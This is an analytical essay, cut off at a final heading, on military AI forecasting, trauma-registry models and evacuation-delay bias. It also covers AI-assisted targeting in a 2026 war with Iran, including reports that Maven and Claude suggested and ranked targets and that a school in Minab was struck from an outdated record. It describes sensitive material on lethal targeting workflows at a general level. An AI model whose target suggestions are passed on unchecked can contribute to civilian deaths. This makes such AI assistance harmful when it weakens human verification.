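A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because the insurgents may stay away if commanders send aircraft to the threatened town. Spahr was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate until July 2020, so he knew the project well, but he was also one of the people responsible for it. He acknowledges that the early predictions were hard to understand and sometimes wrong. The 41 attacks and the long warning times suggest that the system had some ability to predict attacks, but they are not enough to compare it with an experienced analyst, or with a calendar and a list of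 the places that insurgents usually attacked.

### Why insurgent attacks were predictable

Both models benefited from having many events. The random error in an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so a rate estimated from 100 incidents is accurate to within about 10 percent, and one estimated from four incidents to within about 50 percent. Learning which signs come before an attack takes even more examples, because the same signs appear in weeks without an attack.

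The attacks also recurred in the same places. Raven Sentry's analysts used templates of attacks going back to the Soviet war of the 1980s, which one of them had built with Lester Grau of the Army's Foreign Military Studies Office. In some cases insurgents attacked the same spot at the same time of year as their predecessors had, with similar groups and identical weapons. Valleys, government buildings and roads seldom move, and Curtis and colleagues found that roadside bombs often went off along transport links.

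In *Forecasting Conflict Intensity*, Bryce and Sprague (2012) found that overall violence in Afghanistan grew smoothly, with a yearly cycle, from January 2005 to June 2011. Individual groups changed their methods constantly, but the total was much steadier because hundreds of groups were making separate decisions, and when one became less active another often became more so.

The exceptions in Bryce and Sprague's data were spikes on election days that were unrelated to the underlying trend. Many groups had the same reason to attack on those days. A model that only carried last week's violence forward would miss such a spike, although election dates were public and anyone could have added them by hand.

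### Why offensives are different

A large war produces even more incidents than Afghanistan did, so a model has plenty of data on shelling, but it still has very few examples of a major offensive. *STcubeOperator* (2026) uses about 180,000 recorded events from the war in Ukraine between February 2022 and February 2025, or roughly 160 a day, compared with about 35 a day in the War Diary. It identifies only four regions where territory changed hands repeatedly (Donbas, Kharkiv, Kherson and Kursk). In the Kharkiv region, Russian forces occupied an area, lost it to Ukraine in September 2022 and took it again in June 2024.

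Offensives are also centrally planned. Dozens of brigades act on a single decision by the general staff, so their attacks don't average out to a steady rate as independent attacks might. The staff can choose a place because it has been quiet. In the summer of 2022 Ukraine talked openly about an offensive towards Kherson, but in September it broke through in the Kharkiv region. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, where there had been far less fighting than in Donbas. A model that carries past rates forward would have put Donbas at the top of its list both times. It might also have lowered its estimate for a sector where units had stopped firing to hide their preparations.

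The war in Afghanistan ended with something close to a conventional offensive. In the summer of 2021 the Taliban took most of the country's districts, then nearly all the provincial capitals within ten days in August. These were the places Raven Sentry was monitoring, and it was running full-time. Spahr mentions the war's abrupt end but gives no results from those months, which would have been the best available test of whether the system could handle a coordinated campaign.

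A large attack should in one respect be easier to foresee than an insurgent ambush, because an army needs fuel, ammunition, field hospitals and thousands of vehicles, while ten insurgents can gather in a house. Russia's build-up around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22 was plainly visible in satellite images, and a system that searched them for anomalies would have found it. The difficulty was judging what the troops were for. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what experts wrote at the time, finds that many thought an invasion unlikely because Russia stood to lose so much, and that they underestimated the regime's growing willingness to take risks.

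Users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did better. Hanania (2022) recorded their estimated chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 as 49 percent on 2 February and 83 percent on 21 February, three days before the invasion began. These forecasters could weigh speeches, leaked intelligence and troop movements. A model trained on earlier build-ups would have had little to learn from, and its most recent example would have been a false alarm, because Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrew many of them.

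The research field has also moved towards wars that generate frequent events. In a foreword to *Modeling Conflict Dynamics with Spatio-temporal Data* by Zammit-Mangion, Dewar and colleagues (2013), the political scientist Nils Weidmann writes that scholars used to focus on wars between states. He attributes the newer interest in local violence within civil wars partly to the huge increase in detailed data about them.

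### Forecasts from the war in Ukraine

Several models have nevertheless made forecasts about Ukraine, and some did well. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run one of them, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. According to PRIO (2025), VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. For 2026 it forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, less than half the 59,600 already recorded in 2025.

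The forecast is an average over possible futures, including an end to the war. An even chance of immediate peace or 56,600 deaths would also average 28,300, although neither outcome is close to that number. An aid agency can use such an average to divide its budget among countries, but an army surgeon deciding how much blood to store needs to know about the worse outcome.

Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, tested a newer model on the year from August 2024 to July 2025, when 57,166 people died in Ukraine. Across 191 countries, the model's forecasts had an R² of 0.955 one month ahead and 0.897 twelve months ahead, where 1 means that forecasts match outcomes perfectly. These high scores are easier to get than they seem, because death counts differ so much between countries. A model that predicts thousands of deaths in Ukraine and none in Norway already explains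 most of the variation.

The paper's other error measure says more about Ukraine. It squares the errors for all the countries, takes their average, and then takes the square root. One month ahead the result was 105 deaths, against 282 for VIEWS. Even if all of the error came from Ukraine, the forecast there was off by no more than

105 × √191 ≈ 1,450 deaths

An average month in Ukraine had almost 4,800, so this is a respectable result for a war between large armies. For the forecast twelve months ahead, the same calculation gives only an upper limit on the error of about 3,850, so that forecast may have been good or nearly useless. Iacus and colleagues also report that recent violence and its spread to neighbouring areas contributed most to short-term accuracy, and the Afghan model used the same two factors.

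Other forecasts also concern frequent events. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians by province. According to its *CAST methodology*, each forecast covers a four-week period, up to six periods ahead. ACLED (2025) forecast 13,971 events worldwide for January 2025 and put Russia and Ukraine on its watch list. In *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models*, Teagan (2025) used daily and monthly counts of destroyed and captured vehicles and found that neural networks gave the most stable forecasts. But stable forecasts are not necessarily accurate, and a forecast of steady losses will be wrong in a month when an army attacks.

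The forecasts with the shortest lead times concern air raids. In *Predictive Analytics of Air Alerts in the Russian-Ukrainian War*, Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2024) trained a random forest for each of four regions on minute-by-minute alert records through June 2024, then tested the models on the next four months. For each minute, the models predicted whether an alert would be in force 5 or 15 minutes later.

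| Region | Precision, 5 minutes | Recall, 5 minutes | Precision, 15 minutes | Recall, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lviv | 81% | 61% | 68% | 38% |
| Vinnytsia | 93% | 72% | 84% | 63% |
| Kyiv | 96% | 69% | 91% | 65% |
| Kharkiv | 96% | 78% | 86% | 78% |

The models did worst in Lviv, in the far west, where alerts were rarest. Alerts were in force there for only 1.4 percent of the test period, compared with 55 percent in Kharkiv, near the Russian border. This fits the view that forecasting needs frequent events, although distance from the launch sites may matter too.

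The scores include alerts already under way as well as new ones, which makes the task easier. If an average alert lasts an hour, a rule that repeats the current status would have a precision and recall of 92 percent at 5 minutes and 75 percent at 15. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko do not compare their models with that rule, so readers can't tell from the table how well the models predict the start of a raid. The most useful inputs came from neighbouring regions, because drones and missiles cross one region on the way to the next. An alert usually begins after somebody has detected a launch or an approaching aircraft, so the models forecast where a raid is going after the enemy has decided to carry it out.

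The date was also an important input, which the researchers attribute to constantly changing alert patterns. A random forest cannot extend a trend beyond its training period, so it treats every later date much like the last one in its data. If Russia changed its routes or launch times in July, a model trained on data up to June would keep basing its predictions on the old ones until someone retrained it.

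## Casualty records and medical planning

Military hospitals in Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine recorded much the same facts about the wounded, including what hit them, where they were injured and whether they survived. Researchers can therefore compare the two kinds of war patient by patient, which drone video and incident reports do not allow. But most of the records begin when a patient reaches the hospital, which can take days in Ukraine.

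### The US trauma registry

The registry began as an improvised project early in the wars, when staff copied details from paper charts that nurses sent from Landstuhl, the US military hospital in Germany. The Joint Trauma System, which oversees trauma care for the US armed forces, later built it into the world's largest military trauma database. By January 2022 it held 144,637 records on 106,819 patients, according to the Joint Trauma System's *Registries* page.

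Staff can record more than 400 variables for each patient in the DoD Trauma Registry, including vital signs, drugs, blood products, operations and outcome. The main entry rule, given in the Joint Trauma System's *DoD Trauma Registry Data Dictionary* (2018), covers patients who reach a surgical team or hospital within 72 hours of injury and then stay as inpatients, move to another hospital for more care, or die.

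Doctors summarise the severity of a patient's wounds in an injury severity score. They grade each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (almost always fatal), take the worst grade in each of the three most badly injured body regions, and add the squares:

injury severity score = a² + b² + c²

A grade 3 leg wound alone scores 9, the lowest score for a serious case. Adding a grade 4 chest wound raises the score to 25, which counts as critical. The score does not reflect how long the patient waited for treatment.

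### Predictions built on patient records

Medical planners need to know how many patients of each kind to expect. In *Combat injury profiles among U.S. military personnel who survived serious wounds*, D'Souza, MacGregor and colleagues (2022) used a separate Navy database to sort 5,227 cases from Iraq and Afghanistan, each with an injury severity score of 9 or more, into seven groups based on which injuries tend to occur together. Leg injuries made up 19.8 percent of cases and burns 7.4 percent. A planner can multiply these shares by the number of casualties expected, so 1,000 serious casualties would include about 198 leg cases and 74 burn cases. The planner needs another source for the expected number of casualties, which is largely a guess for a war between peers.

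The mix of cases changed even within the earlier wars. Based on D'Souza and colleagues' counts, burns made up 11 percent of cases from 2002 to 2008 but 3 percent from 2009 to 2019. A planner who assumed the earlier mix would continue would have prepared for more than three times the actual share of burns cases.

*Machine Learning for Military Trauma* (Lammers, Marenco and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained on 22,158 registry patients from 2008 to 2016 to forecast blood demand. The models used information from before and on arrival at hospital to predict who would need a massive transfusion, commonly defined as ten or more units of blood in a day. All were more than 90 percent accurate, but a model that always predicted "no" would have been 92.6 percent accurate, because only 7.4 percent of the patients needed a massive transfusion.

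Survival models could help with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Le, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Early mortality risk prediction in acutely injured service members using machine learning*, used registry data on US service members injured from 2003 to 2023. Of the 31,206 who reached hospital alive, 592 (1.9 percent) died. Their best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.985, meaning that if one patient who died and one who survived are picked at random, there is a 98.5 percent chance that the model gives the higher risk to the one who died. A planner estimating how many patients will die also needs well-calibrated risks, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee. The five most influential inputs, none of which measures time since injury, were level of consciousness, blood pressure, the injury severity score, head injury and the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic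 blood pressure.

### What nobody wrote down

The largest gap in the records is care given before casualties reached hospital. *Demonstrating Tactical Combat Casualty Care in Simulated Environments* (Little, Rivera-Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that of roughly 30,000 documented casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, only 10 percent had any record of such care. At most 1 percent, or about 300 people, had enough on record to guide the next stage of care. These figures come from a 2010 article, so they exclude the later years in Afghanistan.

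Other counts are also low. *From Paper to Digital Medical Documentation in the Field* cites one count in which 24 of 363 casualties in Afghanistan in 2013 and 2014 had a completed casualty card, and others in which 18 to 25 percent had some kind of record. Medics are supposed to fill in the card by hand and attach it to the patient's uniform, but under fire they have more urgent things to do, and cards get lost or damaged in transit.

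Missing entries can bias a model. In the registry, a "no" beside a treatment may mean that nobody gave it or nobody recorded it. If medics record only half of the tourniquets they apply, the "no tourniquet" group will contain many people whom a tourniquet saved, and the model will underestimate the benefit of tourniquets.

The registry also often omits people who died before reaching hospital, and the Joint Trauma System warns that this survival bias may distort findings. Whether patients reach hospital alive depends on their wounds, treatment and journey. Staruch, Naumann and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding progressive tissue loss and wound burden in combat casualties*, point out that the British and American registries record neither the size nor the depth of a wound.

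Because good records of care at the point of injury don't exist, Little's team is creating its own. Medics wearing cameras, microphones and wrist sensors treat actors and mannequins, and staff label each procedure to train software to fill in the casualty card. The team planned to record about 2,500 procedures by March 2025 and hoped to reach 100,000 by that September.

The six scripted casualties still resemble those of recent counterinsurgency wars. Three are injured by improvised bombs, two by gunshots, one by a mortar and none by drones. The cause of injury matters little for recognising a tourniquet, which looks the same on any wound. The length of the scenarios is a greater limitation. Each lasts about 20 minutes and ends when evacuation arrives, so software trained on these recordings would have no examples of a medic still treating the same patient ten hours later.

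### Wounds and delays in Ukraine

The published Ukrainian and Russian samples are smaller than the US registry, and the people who compiled them selected patients in different ways:

| Source | Patients | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| D'Souza and colleagues | 5,227 US cases, serious wounds, survivors only, 2002–2019 | 75.9% blast, 20.5% gunshot |
| Bounet and colleagues | 7,758 war-wounded at one hospital in Dnipro, 2022–2024 | Explosions caused 93.2% of injuries in 2022 and 88.5% in 2024; gunshots rose from 2.5% to 7.5% |
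| IStories' *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025) | About 6,000 wounded Russians, outside major offensives | More than 75% drones, 20% artillery, 4% small arms; 14.5 hours to surgery |
| Batchinsky (2026), in *Electronic Medical Systems as Platforms for Trauma Registry-based Knowledge Acquisition* | 2,772 patients in Ukraine, soldiers and civilians not distinguished | Median severity score 9; of 116 tourniquets with recorded times, 47 stayed on for over 6 hours |
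| Lukiianchuk, Barg and colleagues (2026), in *Early Anti-Rhabdomyolysis Infusion Therapy Before Tourniquet Release* | 120 Ukrainian soldiers with leg wounds and prolonged tourniquet use, summer 2023 | Median tourniquet time 4 hours |

Explosions caused most of the injuries in both kinds of war, so a model with a single input for blast would show only a modest change. But in Iraq and Afghanistan the blast often came from a bomb buried in a road, and many of the victims were in vehicles. In Ukraine it comes mostly from shells, rockets and drones. *Clinical guidelines for complex extremity war wound management* (Snelling, Claireaux and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70 percent of Ukrainian casualties to rockets or artillery, while the Russian medics whose study IStories reports attribute most of theirs to drones. The two sides face different weapons, and the mix has changed during the war. Batchinsky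 also warns that his categories for artillery and unspecified explosives may include drone injuries.

The wounds look similar in summary statistics. Batchinsky's median severity score of 9 matches the average in Lammers and colleagues' American sample, and about half of his patients had leg injuries. *Pattern of blast injuries*, a systematic review, finds that explosions in Ukraine injure much the same body regions as in earlier wars, but cites a study that found more extensive wounds than those from Iraq and Afghanistan. A registry without wound sizes could not show that difference. Injuries on the battlefield may also be worse than the matching scores suggest, because the most badly wounded are the least likely to survive a long wait and enter the data.

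The patients are also older. More than half of D'Souza and colleagues' cases were aged 18 to 24, whereas the median age was 38 in Dnipro and 41 in Batchinsky's registry. Older patients generally tolerate severe injury less well. A US force of young professionals would not have this problem at first, but it might if it called up reservists.

Evacuation time differs most. In 2009 Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, ordered that helicopters bring critically wounded troops in Afghanistan to treatment within 60 minutes, and the median transport time fell from 90 minutes to 43. The Russian medics reported that the time to surgery had tripled to 14.5 hours. That is roughly 20 times the Afghan figure, although the two measures don't cover exactly the same journey. A Ukrainian military medic told UNN, in *Evacuation from the battlefield has become significantly more difficult*, that a wait of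 two or three days was exceptional in 2022 but had since become normal. The Kyiv Independent reports that vehicles often cannot get within 10 to 20 kilometres of the most forward positions, and that some of the wounded wait more than a month. Soldiers who carry a casualty on foot move slowly, and a drone can hit the whole group.

### How delay misleads a survival model

A model trained on patients who reached surgery quickly can go wrong in several steps.

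1. Developers train it on people who arrived alive, usually soon after injury. It learns how often patients with certain signs died when surgeons could operate promptly.
2. In the new war, many patients with severe internal bleeding die on the way. The hospital never sees them, so the model makes no prediction for them.
3. Patients who could safely wait an hour develop new problems over twelve. Infection spreads, and a tourniquet that saved a life starts to kill the limb.
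4. The model gives these patients the low risk that similar wounds carried in the old war.
5. If staff use its scores to decide who goes first, they may pass over people who have become the main source of deaths.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Of 1,000 wounded soldiers, 200 have severe internal bleeding and 800 have other wounds.

| | Surgery after 1 hour | Surgery after 12 hours |
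|---|---|---|
| Bleeding patients who die on the way | 40 | 160 |
| Bleeding patients who arrive alive | 160 | 40 |
| Of these, die in hospital | 16 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Other patients who arrive alive | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, die in hospital | 4 (0.5%) | 24 (3%) |
| Hospital death rate | 20 of 960 (2.1%) | 28 of 840 (3.3%) |
| All deaths | 60 | 188 |

A model trained on the rates in the middle column would predict 8 hospital deaths after the long delay (10 percent of 40, plus 0.5 percent of 800), but the actual number is 28. The prediction is also lower than the 20 deaths in the fast war, even though total deaths have tripled, because most of the highest-risk patients no longer reach the hospital.

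Triage suffers more, because putting bleeding patients first covers 16 of the 20 people who will die in hospital when evacuation is fast, but only 4 of 28 after the long delay. Retraining on the new arrivals would correct the hospital death rates, but the data would still leave out the 160 people who died on the way. A blood forecast based on arrivals would leave them out too. With three-quarters fewer bleeding patients reaching the hospital, the forecast would support sending less blood, even though the need had moved closer to the front.

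The real data from Afghanistan contain a similar pattern. Among US casualties with more than minor wounds, 16.0 percent died before reaching hospital in the years before Gates's order and 9.9 percent in the years after it. The share who died after reaching hospital barely changed, from 4.1 percent to 4.3 percent, so hospital deaths alone would not have revealed the improvement. Other care also improved over the same period, so faster helicopters may not explain the whole drop in deaths before hospital.

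This makes hospital results from Ukraine hard to interpret too. Intensive-care mortality in Dnipro fell from 6.8 percent in 2022 to 5.4 percent in 2024. Bounet and colleagues plausibly link the decline to better procedures, but their study excludes people who died before reaching hospital. If evacuation became slower, some of the patients most likely to die may have died before they arrived, which would also lower intensive-care mortality.

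A patient with a tourniquet can be in more danger than his signs on arrival suggest. After several hours without blood, muscle begins to die. Most of the breakdown products stay in the limb until a surgeon releases the tourniquet, when they enter the bloodstream and can cause kidney failure. Lukiianchuk and colleagues note that the clinical signs of this muscle breakdown are usually absent until then. Of their patients, 51 needed dialysis, 28 had an amputation and 20 died within 28 days. A model like Le and colleagues' might have flagged some of them, because their median shock index on arrival was 1.1, well above normal. But without a record of how long the tourniquet had been on, the model couldn't distinguish a leg that had lacked blood for one hour from one that had lacked it for eight.

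Adding time as an input would not be enough if nearly all the patients in the training data arrived quickly. As with the air-alert forecasts, a random forest would treat a 14-hour delay much like the longest delays in its data. The training data would have to include patients who waited that long.

### Which medical lessons still hold

The body responds to blood loss the same way in any war. American and allied doctors identified three main reversible causes of death in Iraq and Afghanistan: massive bleeding from a limb, a blocked airway, and air trapped in the chest under pressure. *Comparison of the Effectiveness of the DNIPRO Gen 2 and SICH Tourniquets* reports that limb bleeding was also the leading preventable cause of death among Ukrainian soldiers in the Donbas fighting before 2022. Tourniquets and transfusion, which don't require helicopters, and faster transport together accounted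 for about 44 percent of the fall in mortality in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to U.S. Medicine's *Mortality Reduced more than 44% During Iraq, Afghanistan Conflicts*.

The rules for using a tourniquet in Iraq and Afghanistan depended on quick evacuation. Doctors there generally removed it within two hours, which is considered safe, whereas tourniquets in Ukraine routinely stay on for more than six, according to *Rhabdomyolysis After Prolonged Tourniquet Application Is Associated with Reversible Acute Kidney Injury*. Many of those casualties have no major damage to a blood vessel and lose a limb unnecessarily. Applying a tourniquet early is still good advice, but it should not be left on until surgery if the surgeon is a day away. During Lukiianchuk and colleagues' study, Ukrainian rules allowed only physicians to loosen a tourniquet or replace it with another dressing, and often none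 were nearby.

Some models may also carry over to a war between peers. *Lessons of war turning data into decisions* describes a random forest that used ten variables from combat patients to predict whether a wound would heal after surgeons closed it. Civilian patients had similar inflammatory responses and the same rate of wound failure, so the model may work for them. This is encouraging evidence that a model based on physiology can still work when the patients and weapons change. But injured civilians, like the combat patients, usually reach hospital quickly, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model would work after a long delay.

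### What medical services have changed

French military doctors have revised their rules on transfusion because air defences may prevent helicopters from reaching the wounded. *Revised French military transfusion doctrine for large-scale combat operations* describes early transfusion as a way to keep casualties alive until someone can stop the bleeding, not as a substitute for surgery. Ukrainians already use this approach in some places, often relying on "walking blood banks", in which people nearby donate fresh blood when a casualty needs it.

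*Qualitative assessment of point of injury to Role 2+ combat casualty care* (2025) draws on interviews with 36 people, most of them Ukrainian medical staff. It finds that small surgical units near the front lose effectiveness very quickly in large-scale combat, and recommends strengthening these units or moving larger hospitals closer. Moving the hospitals is difficult because they are kept far back to protect them from missiles and drones.

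Ukraine is also improving its records. According to Batchinsky, its armed forces introduced an electronic version of the casualty card in 2025 and planned to extend it to all the security forces in 2026. His registry had grown to 3,250 patients by August 2026, but it still relies on case reports for what happened before patients reached hospital, so it has the same gap as the American registry.

In Britain, Snelling and colleagues rewrote the military guidelines for limb wounds to suit large-scale combat. A panel of 13 surgeons dropped eight of the 29 recommendations from 2011 and ended with 21 new ones. The guidelines no longer set fixed volumes for washing out wounds, and they allow drinking water for the first cleaning. They also give more weight to infection, partly because patients with the worst bleeding may not live to reach a surgeon and because many wounds in Ukraine contain bacteria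 that resist most drugs.

Under British plans, the aim is still to get a casualty to surgery within two hours of injury. The new guidelines allow surgeons up to 12 hours to cut away dead and dirty tissue from high-energy wounds, such as shrapnel wounds, and up to 24 hours for less urgent ones. With the 14.5-hour delay that the Russian medics reported, a soldier with a shrapnel wound would reach surgery after the 12-hour limit.

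## The 2026 war with Iran: mass targeting against a state

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and US forces used AI to help select and rank their targets. Iran is not a peer, but it has naval bases, air defences, weapons factories and a large missile force. The war is the closest US forces have come to using AI targeting software against a peer.

The software was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and takes in detections from the project's image-recognition models. The data-software company Palantir builds it. The system had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

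### From a detection to an order

In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of the platform from 179 data sources, including drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many had their own formats, and analysts used to carry printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, estimated in March 2026 that staff had once spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it.

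CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report from a Georgetown University research centre, breaks the targeting process into six steps. In the current software they work roughly like this:

1. Find. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target.
2. Identify. An analyst accepts or corrects the label and compares it with other feeds, such as a radar signal from the same spot.
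3. Filter. Staff remove anything they may not lawfully attack.
4. Prioritise. The software proposes an order of importance.
5. Assign. It ranks the aircraft, ships or batteries that could attack the target by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. Fire. A commander approves the strike and the order goes out from the same screen. Drone or satellite feeds then show the damage.

A target can also come from a database. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps records of thousands of potential enemy sites, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping the record current. Planners call a site they select in advance a deliberate target. Such a site may have been found and identified years earlier, and the platform starts from whatever category and coordinates the record contains.

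Language models came later. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary language, or have it summarise documents or suggest courses of action. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Katrina Manson that such models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. An anonymous official told her that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published the measurements behind either number, and a faster process may be more or less accurate than the one it replaced.

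Accounts differ on how much Claude does. The Decoder, an AI news site, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders asking the combined system for a list of one type of target, such as radar stations, which the system then ranks by importance.

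### Rehearsals in North Carolina

The 18th Airborne Corps developed this way of working in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that began as a tabletop game in 2020. An officer told C4ISRNET (2021) that the series aimed for an advantage in "large-scale combat operations", so it was never about counterinsurgency. Janes reported that the exercises moved Maven from aerial video to satellite photographs and radar images. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, General Michael Kurilla, who had told the corps to become the Army's first "AI-enabled" one, later took over CENTCOM and brought elements of Maven into its work.

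In the December 2020 exercise, the corps took 743 minutes to pass a target digitally to the unit that would fire. By 2024 it took less than one minute, according to MeriTalk (2024). In the 2023 and 2024 exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and handled targets that appeared at short notice.

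The figures in the second comparison are probably less comparable than they seem. Twenty people in an exercise depend on satellite operators, engineers and intelligence agencies outside the room, and the 2003 figure may include more of that supporting work. The organisers of an exercise can also know what is on the range, while nobody had equivalent knowledge in Iraq. But even a fifth of the reported saving would be very large.

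The saving comes mostly from moving information between people and machines, and a person still needs just as much time to think about a target. CSET described the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. That may be enough for some decisions, such as which battery should fire, but deciding whether a building is still a barracks usually takes longer.

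In the last exercise before the war, in December 2025, a rocket-launcher crew received targeting data from Maven while training to deploy from a transport aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of War, the Pentagon's new name.

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Comparisons with Task Force 714's raids in Iraq and the alleged strikes that Airwars counted in Somalia give a sense of the change in scale, although a raid on a house is not equivalent to a missile strike on a radar.

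| Campaign | Attacks | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force 714 in Iraq, August 2006 | 300 raids | 10 |
| Somalia, the two years after Maven arrived | 153 alleged strikes | 0.2 |
| Iran, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 targets | More than 1,000 |
| Iran, to 11 March | 5,500 targets | About 460 |
| Iran, first 38 days | More than 13,000 targets | About 340 |

The 13,000 included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to the White House count that Klare cites. The White House called all 13,000 legitimate military targets, but The New York Times and other news organisations documented destroyed civilian facilities.

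CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but this is a doubtful measure of the software's effect. In March 2003 the United States and its allies attacked several hundred targets in Iraq in a single night, also from prepared lists. The number of targets a force can hit in a day depends on its aircraft, missiles and staff, and on how many of them it chose beforehand. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official as saying that the United States had spent decades developing plans and targets for a war with Iran, and reports that planners added hundreds more locations in the last weeks.

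Maven contributed to those plans by suggesting targets, issuing their coordinates and ranking them by importance. But nobody has published how many of the 13,000 were first detected by a model and how many came from old records, so it is impossible to tell how much the war depended on image recognition. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, says the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites it already knows.

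Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. On paper, legal advisers review each nominated target, an officer at about three-star rank usually approves it, and reviewers look at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Pentagon has not released the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected, which would show how much these reviews mattered. Rejecting one in five would mean that the reviewers were checking the targets, but rejecting almost none could mean either that the list was excellent or that the approval was a formality.

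The number of targets alone makes careful checking a lot of work. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to re-check a fixed target by obtaining a current image, comparing it with older ones and searching public records. Then 1,000 targets take 2,000 hours, which would occupy 167 analysts for a 12-hour shift, or a cell of 20 for more than eight days. Software that lets 20 people issue as many orders as 2,000 people could doesn't reduce this work unless it also does some of the checking.

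### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were arriving to take their children home. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Earlier counts were as high as 182.

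The Pentagon finished most of its investigation months ago but had still not released it in late November. The public's information comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters and from commercial satellite images. These sources agree on the basic cause. CENTCOM used coordinates from a DIA record that still described the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The school stood less than 100 yards from the base, on land that had once belonged to it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Amnesty International's finding that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

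Several people could have caught the error. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the official target database. According to the New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

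There were also warnings just before the strike. The platform on which staff developed targets had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the two sources who spoke to Cohen for *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* are right, senior commanders chose to bypass the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

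#### What part AI played

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti reached the same conclusion and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing old and new images or doing a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

Later reporting gave AI a larger role. In September Bloomberg reported that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and an overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's findings, says some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence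 behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most later stories about AI at Minab repeat this one investigation, so they don't confirm each other.

The two versions are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. People created the wrong record and left it uncorrected, which was enough to put the school on a target list with or without Maven. The software passed the record on, probably with a rank attached, to staff who had little time and assumed the software had checked more than it had. No published evidence suggests that a computer-vision model misidentified the school as a barracks. It is unknown whether commanders would have struck the school without Maven. They might have reached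 it a week later, after someone had looked at a new image, or struck it the same morning, because it was apparently already on the list.

Albergotti's account also explains why the image comparison he recommends may never have happened. Reviewers normally ask for a computer-vision check when they notice an anomaly, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for one here. A reviewer has no reason to ask when a building marked as part of a naval base stands beside one. To catch a case like this, the check would have to run on every target, including those that look ordinary.

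Adding more reviewers would not have helped much if they all relied on the same record. If two independent checks each miss one error in ten, only one error in a hundred gets past both, but about one in ten still gets through when both reviewers read the same database entry. The Pentagon had also cut back the staff most likely to check other sources. Bloomberg reported that CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

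Old records decay even when each one was correct on the day somebody wrote it. If a share r of sites changes use each year, then after t years

share of records out of date = 1 − (1 − r)^t

If r is 1 percent, 10 records in 1,000 are wrong after one year and 96 after ten. The real rate for Iran is unknown, but the school's record was about ten years out of date. Reviewing every record each year would take a large staff, but change-detection software could compare images across a whole list and send only the sites that looked different to people for review.

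#### What remains in dispute

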